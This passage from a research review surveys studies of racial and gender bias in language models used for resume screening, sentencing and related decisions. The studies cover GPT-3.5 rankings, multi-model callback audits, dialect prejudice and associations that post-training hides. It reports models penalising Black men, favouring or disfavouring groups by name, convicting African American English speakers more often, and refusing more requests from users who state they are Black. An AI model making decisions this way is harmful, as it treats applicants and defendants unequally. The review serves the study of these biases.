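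The result also provides little evidence about chat models, because an embedding model writes no reply and so cannot follow an instruction to be fair or decline to rank people. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* distinguishes embedding models from chat models and notes that resume length and how often a name appears in ordinary text also affected the rankings. A rare name might lower a resume's score partly because it is rare. That would still hurt the applicant, but it is a different fault from having learned to associate Black people with being bad employees. Employers who search large resume databases may well use embedding models, so the finding matters for hiring even if it does not apply to chatbots.

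### The Bloomberg test and its critic

The best-known test from this period was a Bloomberg investigation by Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, recorded in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank eight nearly identical resumes for each of four jobs at large companies. Each resume carried a name from one of eight groups: men and women who were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian. They repeated each ranking 1,000 times, with new names and a new order. Their main conclusion, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias*, was that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups strongly enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination. Resumes with Black names were the least likely to come first for financial analyst and software engineer. Those with Black women's names, for example, came first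 for the engineering job 11% of the time, compared with 12.5% under an even split.

Bloomberg published its data, and Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, checked whether chance could explain the differences. If a model has no preference, each group should come first about 125 times in 1,000. Lerner used a chi-squared test, which adds up the deviations from that number:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{g=1}^{8} \frac{(O_g - 125)^2}{125},$$

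where $O_g$ is the number of times group $g$ came first. A large total means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Job | GPT-3.5, p-value | GPT-4, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| HR specialist | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Software engineer | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Retail manager | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The re-analysis weakens Bloomberg's claims, especially those about GPT-4 and software engineers. But the table does not support its headline, "ChatGPT isn't racist", because GPT-3.5 treated the groups differently for two of the four jobs. Lerner runs interviewing.io, which sells interview practice to engineers, and so has a commercial interest in the article's other conclusion, that software is bad at judging people from their resumes.

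The test is also blunt. It asks whether any of the eight groups differ, which mixes race with gender. The result for HR specialists may owe a lot to gender, since Bloomberg reported that GPT seldom put men first for that job. And 1,000 rankings are too few to find a small effect. The standard deviation of one group's share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.125 \times 0.875}{1000}} \approx 0.0105,$$

or about one percentage point. Lerner calculates a shortfall of 1.5 points for Black candidates and presents it as smaller than the 2.1 points in the large field experiment by Kline and colleagues. Measured against an expected share of 12.5%, though, 1.5 points is a drop of 12%, compared with 8% for the human employers. Lerner concedes in a footnote that a larger sample might have revealed a bias.

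### A test that found no racial bias

An earlier audit, *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, found no significant racial bias in the main chatbots of its day, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) added names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment to 334 resumes from information technology, teaching and construction, and asked each chatbot whether each resume suited a given job category, yes or no. They then compared the rate of yes answers by race among the resumes that belonged to the category. The method could detect a large bias, because it showed that Claude discriminated heavily against women who mentioned a pregnancy or a maternity break and favoured Democrats over Republicans.

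Veldanda and colleagues' test could not have detected a small racial gap. Each job category had about 110 resumes, each with two white and two Black names. If a model accepted around 90% of them, the gap would have needed to reach roughly six percentage points to count as significant. The test would probably have missed the 2.12-point gap in favour of white names that Gao and colleagues later measured in GPT-3.5 with 24,024 pairs. Deciding whether a builder's resume belongs under "construction" also leaves little room for prejudice about how good a builder the person is. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that developers had already worked on the most obvious kinds of bias, including race and gender. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* notes that another audit found extensive racial bias in the same version of GPT-3.5. The conflict probably has a lot to do with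 how each team built its test.

### The penalty on Black men

The best evidence for the view came a little later, from a study by An, Huang, Lin and Tai. They generated about 361,000 resumes for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions. They then assigned names at random and asked the models to score each resume from 0 to 100.

The first version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covers only GPT-3.5. Compared with white men, its scores were

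$$+0.379 \text{ for Black women}, \quad +0.223 \text{ for white women}, \quad -0.303 \text{ for Black men},$$

after adjusting for qualifications, job and state. All three differences were highly significant. A simple comparison of Black and white candidates would have missed most of this. The white average, relative to white men, is $(0 + 0.223)/2 \approx 0.112$. The Black average is $(0.379 - 0.303)/2 = 0.038$. The difference is only about 0.07 points, because the bonus for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men.

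An average gap of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale can still affect who advances. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the average reflects a few resumes dropping by a whole step while most stayed where they were. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would advance, and Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than comparable white men. This is a relative loss of about 4%, roughly half the loss for Black applicants in Kline and colleagues' experiment. White women would be 1.4 points more likely to advance than comparable white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

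An, Huang and colleagues checked the result in several ways. The penalty on Black men appeared both in jobs with many Black workers and in jobs with few. The pattern held when the researchers added a full job posting to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement, and in repeated samples of a fifth of the resumes. The penalty seemed larger for applicants from Republican states, but the study included only five states, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

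The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 adds four later chat models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models gave women higher scores, but accounts differ on how many penalised Black men. The abstract says "many models", while the researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), says "most models" in one place and describes the pattern as consistent across all five in another. "Most" is the safer reading. Across the models, the biases changed the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

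This study is harder to dismiss than the earlier audits because it has a large sample, uses complete resumes judged one at a time, and tests models from four developers. It also fits some of the earlier evidence. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models never favoured Black men over white men, and all three models that An, Acquaye and colleagues tested on "somewhat qualified" applicants preferred white men to Black men. But the study suggests that the disadvantage may be specific to Black men. If GPT-3.5 had simply learned that employers look down on Black applicants, it should have marked down Black women as well, but it gave them the highest scores of all. A stereotype specific to Black men, perhaps the association with crime that appears in *The Pile*, would fit better. In VoxDev, the researchers suggest, though they tested neither explanation, that models absorbed such a stereotype from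 their training data and that developers' attempts to remove bias may have overcompensated for some groups.

### Older models and newer evidence

Most of these findings concern commercial models that their developers have since replaced. These include GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (which appears in nearly every audit here), GPT-4, Bard, the early version of Claude, and by now GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who downloaded the Llama and Mistral models, however, can keep running them, and a small recruitment firm might. The older audits are evidence of what training on human text can produce, but only weak evidence of the results an employer would get from a current commercial model.

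A more recent study of some newer models supports the view only in part. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each model acted as a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate whose race was given in the prompt. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements. In each pair, one advertisement welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which research on elite hiring has linked to the exclusion of minorities.

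| | Inclusive advertisement | Exclusionary advertisement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White candidates | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black candidates | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |

The exclusionary wording lowered Black candidates' scores more than twice as much as white candidates' scores, which suggests that the models had learned which groups such phrases tend to exclude. Yet Black candidates never scored below white ones. They scored much higher with the inclusive wording and about the same with the exclusionary wording. Unlike in screening, the models rated how well a job suited the candidate, so a low score could reflect a prediction that a Black candidate would be unhappy there. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi had the models play job seekers, Black personas showed less interest than white ones in the jobs with exclusionary wording, 6.88 against 7.42. A job board that used such a model for recommendations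 might steer Black users away from those employers without rejecting anyone.

There is also evidence from real hiring, but it involves a different kind of software. The Stanford University article *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes a study of over four million applications processed by Pymetrics, a company whose algorithms recommend candidates based on simple computer games. Across all jobs, the recommendations met the four-fifths rule. When each job was examined separately, however, 26% of Black applicants had applied for a position where the recommendations broke the rule by disadvantaging Black candidates. Real applicants may differ in how they play, so the study does not isolate the effect of race. Prejudice in written text cannot explain the gaps, because the algorithms scored gameplay, not resumes.

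## The case that later chat models favour Black candidates

On this view, whatever bias GPT-3 learned from the web, later chat models give a Black applicant the same chance as an equally qualified white applicant, or a slightly better one. Several research teams have found this separately, using models from American, European and Chinese developers. Some teams stated the person's race and others only implied it with a name, and their tasks ranged from hiring teachers to approving loans. In one audit of 14 models, none of the 13 released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured white names. If this view is right, discrimination against white applicants is now the more likely error, and an employer who checks only for discrimination against Black applicants will miss it.

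### Seventy kinds of decision

Some of the first detailed evidence came from Anthropic's tests of its own model, Claude 2. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues asked the model 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to offer someone a job, approve a mortgage or grant parole. A language model had drafted 96 questions, and the researchers dropped those with faults, such as a "yes" that did not clearly benefit the person. Each question described someone in a paragraph that mostly supported a "yes" but raised some doubts. The researchers filled in every combination of five races, three genders and nine ages, which made 9,450 prompts. In a second set, a name replaced the stated race and gender.

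Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability that Claude 2 gave to "yes" and converted it to log odds,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})}.$$

They then estimated how much each characteristic changed this number, compared with a white man of 60, and called the result the discrimination score. If the white man has a 50% chance of a yes, a characteristic with a score of 1 raises that to 73%. Log odds are useful here because many of the answers were close to a certain yes. A rise of three percentage points, from 95% to 98%, cuts the chance of rejection by more than half and counts as almost 1 on this scale.

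When the prompt stated race and gender, Claude 2 favoured all four non-white groups over white people, and women and non-binary people over men. It disfavoured people over 60. The advantage for Black people appeared in nearly all of the 70 decisions. It remained when the prompts were rewritten in several ways, including one version with typing errors and one that implied a preference for a "clean-cut all-American type". Emotional wording increased the differences, and formal bullet points reduced them.

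Names produced a much smaller advantage than stated race, and for Black names it was not statistically significant. Employers usually see only a name, so this weakens the study as evidence about hiring. The smaller effect may be partly because Claude 2 did not recognise some of the Black names as Black. Human raters recognised all the white names as white but only 58% of the Black names as Black, and the ambiguous ones included Jada Williams and Naomi Green.

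OpenAI (2024) used the same method to test its o1 models, which reason before they answer. Compared with the earlier GPT-4o, o1 gave less weight to race, gender and age when the prompt only implied them, but more when the prompt stated them. OpenAI's summary counts any such weight as bias, whichever group benefits, so it shows that these characteristics still affected a later model's decisions, but not which group they favoured.

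### Real applications for teaching jobs

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested models on real job applications, which are longer and messier than Tamkin and colleagues' paragraphs. Gaebler's team obtained 1,373 applications to a Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a resume and a video interview. Of these applicants, 45% were Black and 39% were white. The team made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and had the models rate them.

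The first version of the study tested eight models, and the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), tested eleven from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly above white candidates, and women above men. The racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models. In the supplement, Gaebler and colleagues calculate that the ratings would lead to hiring gaps of a few percentage points, which would be largest if the employer hired only candidates with the top rating.

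To test whether the models favoured minority teachers because the district had a diverse population, the researchers replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favoured minority candidates. It also did so when it was given only resumes, when it gave ratings without first writing a summary, and when it was instructed to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. The result seems robust for teachers, but it covers only one occupation. Models may have learned that schools in general want a more diverse staff, in which case the preference would not carry over to warehouses or banks.

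### Fourteen models and one set of resumes

The audit by Gao and colleagues covers many more employers. They used the same 24,024 matched pairs of candidates for all 14 models and tested gender in the same way for 13 of them. The table gives the favoured group and the callback gap in percentage points. Parentheses mark gaps that chance could easily explain.

| Model | Release | Callback rate (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
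|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | white, 2.12 | men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (Black, 0.35) | women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | Black, 0.61 | women, 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black, 3.01 | women, 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | (Black, 0.16) | women, 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | Black, 0.37 | (women, 0.03) |
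| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | (Black, 0.16) | women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | women, 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | women, 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | Black, 0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | Black, 1.04 | women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (Black, 0.14) | (men, 0.11) |
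| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | Black, 0.67 | women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | women, 0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

All 13 later models called back Black names more often than white names. Nine of the gaps are significant at the usual 5% threshold, and seven remain so after the Bonferroni correction for testing many models. The largest gap, 3.01 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, is close to the 3.20 points by which the human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study favoured white names. It is far smaller relative to the callback rate, however, as Llama called back Black names about 7% more often than white names, while the human employers called back white names about 50% more often than Black names.

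A model with a small gap can still strongly favour one group when the name changes its answer. Gemma 4 gave the two candidates different answers in only 547 pairs, but it favoured the Black candidate in 65% of those. That is almost as consistent as GPT-3.5, which favoured the white candidate in 68% of the pairs where its answers differed.

Gao and colleagues also trace the change within model families. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names (GPT-3.5) to favouring Black names (GPT-4o-mini) to no clear preference (GPT-5.4-mini). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured Black names, but Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap. The researchers take these differences as a sign that post-training changed between releases. The Llama comparison is weak evidence of that, because the second model is also almost nine times as large.

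On gender, GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured men, and ten of the other twelve significantly favoured women. Gao and colleagues report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would fit a single change in post-training that helped both groups. But the correlation, calculated from the figures in the table, is about 0.31 for all 13 models and −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so among the later models a preference for women does not predict a preference for Black candidates. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest gap in favour of women and no significant racial gap.

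Women's advantage in callbacks may not extend to pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 resumes. Every model gave the male versions more on average, by about 1% to 3%, including GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for callbacks in Gao and colleagues' audit. Part of the difference came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Salary estimates may also be partly predictions of what employers pay, so a model could favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them. Racial differences in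 the salary estimates varied by model.

A much larger set of judgements supports the claim about race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put different names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 judged people with Black names more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. For Arab names the average was 7.6 points. The favourable treatment seems to be specific to questions about hiring, however. Eighteen of the 19 models judged people with Black names less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, and 18 judged them more aggressive, though by only about 1 point.

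### Did the direction change with a new generation?

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across generations of models, but they tested only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2, also from 2023, already favoured minority people when the prompt stated their race. Gaebler and colleagues found the same general tendency in a test that included Claude 2 and another early model, Claude Instant.

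GPT-3.5 is a doubtful baseline for a shift towards Black candidates, because it favoured white names in Gao and colleagues' audit but minority candidates in Gaebler and colleagues'. The difference may come from the model version or the task. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024. Gao and colleagues list the model as released in May 2023 but give no version number, and such a name can refer to whichever version is current. Gao and colleagues asked for a single word about short profiles for many kinds of job, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a summary and ratings of long applications from teachers. An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black women higher than white men, and Black men lower. There is good evidence that later chat models do not favour white names in simple tests, but much weaker evidence that chat models before 2024 generally did.

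Gao and colleagues' test is also narrower than many real uses. They asked for one-word answers and switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. An employer might let the model reason first, which could reduce the influence of race or merely produce a justification for an existing preference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried this with two models in an exploratory hiring test, and a small advantage for Black names in the ratings shrank.

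Gao and colleagues' table offers little support for a general trend towards neutrality in newer models, although they suggest that GPT-5.4-mini's result may be a sign of one. The average gap in favour of Black names is 1.03 points for the 2024 models (mostly because of Llama 3.1 8B), 0.53 for the 2025 models and 0.86 for the 2026 models. GLM-5.1, the newest, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The names also affected GPT-5.4-mini's answers, which differed in 1,775 pairs, almost twice as many as GPT-4o-mini's, but the differences nearly cancelled out.

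Other recent tests point towards neutrality. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Callback rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval rules out an average gap of even one point in either direction. But they used only 12 resumes, so an unusual set could have hidden a preference.

Young and Matthews (2026) found a similar result in medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, they had 17 models assess patients who differed only in race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When they corrected within each model separately, a few remained significant, and those favoured Black patients. Their estimates for opioid prescriptions were too imprecise to rule out sizeable differences, so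 the evidence of equal treatment is stronger for pain ratings. These tests suggest that some recent models are close to neutral, but Gao and colleagues' results show that GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 are not.

### Overcorrection as a hypothesis

Supporters of the view usually explain the preference as overcorrection, in which a model picks up prejudice in pretraining and its developer goes too far in training it not to act on that prejudice. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude 2 may have overgeneralised from prompts meant to counteract racism and sexism, and so come to treat the affected groups more favourably overall. They also suggest that the people who rated its replies may have had different preferences from the median American voter. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training but say that the cause is unclear.

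Törnberg suggests that the effect might be strongest in hiring because developers have good reason to train against racial bias there. Unequal treatment of names like Emily and Lakisha is one of the most famous forms of racial bias and one of the easiest to test. Developers have less reason to check whether a model rates people with names like Lakisha as self-disciplined. This would explain why the same models could favour applicants with Black names for a job and still rate them lower on character.

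None of these three studies tested the explanation, because all of them examined finished models. Later models also differ from GPT-3.5 in their pretraining data. GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, according to OpenRouter's *OpenAI* page for the model, while newer models were trained on later text, which may discuss race and hiring differently.

A model's scores might also reflect what the employer wants. In the study by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, models scored white candidates below Black, Hispanic and Asian ones when job advertisements had inclusive wording. The researchers call this "prosocial overcorrection", but some of those advertisements openly welcomed underrepresented applicants, so scoring them higher could be a reasonable reading of the employer's wishes.

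Models may also treat the same qualifications as more impressive in someone who probably faced more obstacles. Wang and colleagues note that some human employers do this. They tested for overcorrection more directly by comparing base models with the chat models built from them, and found that post-training moves decisions in favour of Black candidates.

### A fault or a fair counterweight?

Gao and colleagues consider a slight preference for Black candidates a fault, just like the opposite preference, because a screening tool should treat equally qualified people equally. A white applicant who loses an interview because of their name has been wronged even if other employers discriminate against Black applicants. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* also warns against treating the preference as a "fairness fix", because overcorrection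 can have undesirable effects.

One argument for a model that favours Black applicants is that it could offset discrimination elsewhere in the labour market. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, large employers contacted white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants. If half of employers behaved like that and the other half used a model with an equal gap in favour of Black applicants, Black and white people who applied everywhere would have the same overall chance of being contacted. If only the model were made neutral, Black applicants would still be contacted less often. A defender might add that equal resumes do not always mean equal ability, because someone who has faced discrimination may have had to be better to get the same jobs.

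But the two gaps would rarely cancel out exactly for individual applicants. Discrimination is concentrated in certain companies, and a Black applicant rejected by one of them gains nothing from a preference at a company in another city or industry. Nobody chose the size of the preference either. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it ranged from 0.14 to 3.01 points among the later models, depending on which one the employer used. The preference may also miss some of the people who most need it, since a study summarised in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* found that leading models put Black men at a disadvantage. And the argument from past exclusion doesn't justify Claude 2's treatment of people over 60.

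A defender of this preference can answer that a rough remedy is better than none. Whether that answer holds largely depends on whether someone chose the remedy. An employer that openly adopts a preference can explain it, limit it and check whether it works. An employer that buys a model with a hidden preference can't do these things, and may not know the preference exists.

Tamkin and colleagues leave the moral question to the wider debate over affirmative action, but they want people who use a model to be able to control the preference. They added instructions to the prompt, such as a warning that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences, or a request to decide as if the person's protected characteristics were hidden. The two most effective instructions reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15, a score that would move a 50% chance to about 54%. The decisions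 otherwise stayed close to the originals, with a correlation of about 0.92.

This control may not be reliable elsewhere. Gaebler and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidelines, but this did not remove its preference. Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks found simple instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details.

Federal law also generally forbids American employers to favour applicants of any race. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. White applicants could likewise bring a discrimination claim against an employer whose model favoured Black names.

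## The case that post-training hides prejudice without removing it

When a prompt asks about Black people, a chat model usually describes them in flattering terms. On this view, it still judges them badly when the prompt only implies their race. The model learns the prejudice in pretraining, and post-training changes how it responds when race comes up, because the people who write and rank the training examples notice an insult to Black people but not a slightly lower opinion of someone who writes "finna" for "about to". This leaves covert bias, which appears when group membership is implied but not when it is stated. If the view is right, an audit that states an applicant's race mostly tests what developers have already fixed. An employer could take a good result as proof of fairness while the model marks Black applicants down for the way they write.

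### The same message in two dialects

The main evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), a study of African American English. Its features include "be" for habitual actions, as in "they be feelin too real", and sentences without "is" or "are". The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character.

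They began with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective on a list. The score for an adjective $x$ is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American English})}{P(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}.$$

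A score of 0.1 means that the dialect makes the adjective about 10% more probable. Nothing in the prompt mentions race. People who speak different dialects often write about different things, so the researchers repeated the test with tweets that differed in meaning as well as dialect. The results were similar. To measure stated attitudes, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white".

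The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933 and last repeated in 2012, in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) lists the five adjectives that each model linked most strongly to Black people or to the dialect.

| Model | Race stated | Race implied by dialect |
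|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-2, a base model, produced mostly unpleasant words whether the prompt stated the race or used the dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, produced only praise when the prompt stated the race and only insults when it used the dialect.

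Hofmann and colleagues call these covert stereotypes more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven, because the Americans in the earlier studies were describing a named group, while the models were describing the writers of particular tweets. People might have judged those writers just as harshly after reading the same tweets.

Dialect also signals class, education and informality, so a model could associate the tweets with negative traits because of those signals rather than race. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, human listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more working-class and less educated when the speaker used African American English. To check whether such signals explained the models' stereotypes, Hofmann and colleagues ran their method on Appalachian English, Indian English and text with errors. They concluded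 that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could adequately explain the stereotypes.

Class probably still accounts for part of the effect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found strong prejudice where the American racial divide plays no part. GPT-5 Mini, a later chat model, almost always paired German dialect speakers with "uneducated". Schooling would not explain "dirty" or "suspicious" as easily.

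### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after a tweet in African American English. The occupations with the lowest scores, such as psychologist, professor and economist, require a degree. The highest scores went to occupations such as cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian. More prestigious jobs tended to have lower scores, though the scores explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

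In a third test, the models had to reach a verdict on a person accused of an unspecified crime, with one of the tweets given as the defendant's statement. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second version, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

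The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, and the researchers withheld all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, so the figures do not predict how much dialect would matter in a real trial. Most of the data also came from older models trained without human feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accounted for only a quarter of the test conditions for convictions and a sixth of those for death sentences. Still, every model convicted speakers of the dialect more often, and every model except T5 sentenced them to death more often.

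It is less clear how this would affect hiring. Most resumes are in standard English, so a prejudice against dialect would have to enter through other text. Hofmann and colleagues point to social-media posts, which some employers already analyse automatically. The prejudice could also enter through interview transcripts, like those in the teaching applications Gaebler and colleagues used.

### What human feedback changed

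Hofmann and colleagues tested whether post-training helps by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with an early version of GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They averaged the favourability of the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2, where "cruel" scores −1.81 and "brilliant" scores 1.86.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Race implied by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |
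| Difference | 1.37 | 2.08 |

The difference between stated and implied attitudes grew by half, entirely because stated attitudes improved. Implied attitudes became very slightly less negative, a change that chance could easily explain. Hofmann and colleagues therefore found no significant increase in covert prejudice in this comparison, their only direct test of their claim that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice. The result is better evidence that human feedback left the prejudice in place than that it made the prejudice worse. The comparison also covers only two models, and it isolates the effect of human feedback only if OpenAI changed nothing else important between them.

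Increasing model size had a similar effect. Larger models predicted text in African American English better, but they linked the dialect more strongly to the stereotypes of 1933, even as their stated attitudes improved.

The researchers' explanation is that developers remove the racism they know about. Data filters and human feedback both target open insults, while the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Some training steps may even disadvantage African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that quality and toxicity filters remove the dialect disproportionately, and that it makes up as little as 0.007% of documents in some major datasets. It also describes the main finding of *Rejected Dialects* (2025), that reward models often score standard English higher and are about 4% less accurate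 on text in the dialect. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect, and perhaps to treat it as inferior.

Haq and Saldías found that two small chat models refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black, but refused almost none when the request was written in African American English. Safety training seems to make models react to a user's stated race but not to dialect.

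### Word associations and paired decisions

Word-association tests, like dialect tests, can get past a model's stated attitudes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with good and bad words. They first confirmed that GPT-4 looked fair on standard tests. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, for example, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time.

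They then gave eight chat models a list of words and asked them to write "black" or "white" after each one. The score for race is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{negative words given to "black"}}{\text{all words given to "black"}} + \frac{\text{positive words given to "white"}}{\text{all words given to "white"}} - 1,$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a perfect stereotype. In one reply, GPT-4 gave all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white", for a score of 1. Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, the models showed a significant bias in 19, and the larger models tended to show more. The associations were much weaker when Bai and colleagues used names in place of the word "black".

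In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then decided which to recommend for an executive job and which for a secretarial job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. In a real audit, the researcher keeps the qualifications equal, but here the model wrote the profiles and could have given the candidates different strengths. It also had to give each candidate a different job, so even a faint association could determine who got which.

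Bias shrank when the model assessed one person at a time. GPT-4 then approved about 97% of favourable assignments for people from marginalised groups and 93% for everyone else, which resembles the slight preference for minority candidates in recent hiring audits. But it also approved about 85% of unfavourable assignments for marginalised people, compared with 59% for others. A test limited to desirable jobs would not have detected this second gap.

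When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks, its associations predicted its decisions. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, where its first answer could have influenced its second. The researchers had also written the decisions to match the word lists. They acknowledge that this matching limits how far the result applies to realistic tasks, and that psychologists disagree about whether implicit bias predicts behaviour in people.

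In the statistics blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) makes the broader objection that such findings should surprise nobody. Post-training adjusts a model's responses to the kinds of prompt it covers, and the older associations return on other prompts. There are so many possible prompts that researchers can always find some that reveal a bias, and the size of the effect depends on which ones they pick. Jessica recommends testing tasks that people are likely to use, such as ranking resumes. She accepts most of the view's account of post-training but disputes the importance of the remaining bias, which depends on how often real prompts fall outside the kinds that post-training covers.

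### When the model does not recognise race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used 9,232 prompts to compare the base version of Llama 3 70B with the chat version that Meta built from it. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". The base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the chat model 8.1%. Other prompts asked the model to pair the words itself, as in Bai and colleagues' test. By this measure, post-training made covert bias worse. The base model linked "black" to the negative words 64.1% of the time and the chat model 91.4%, whereas an unbiased model would do so about half the time.

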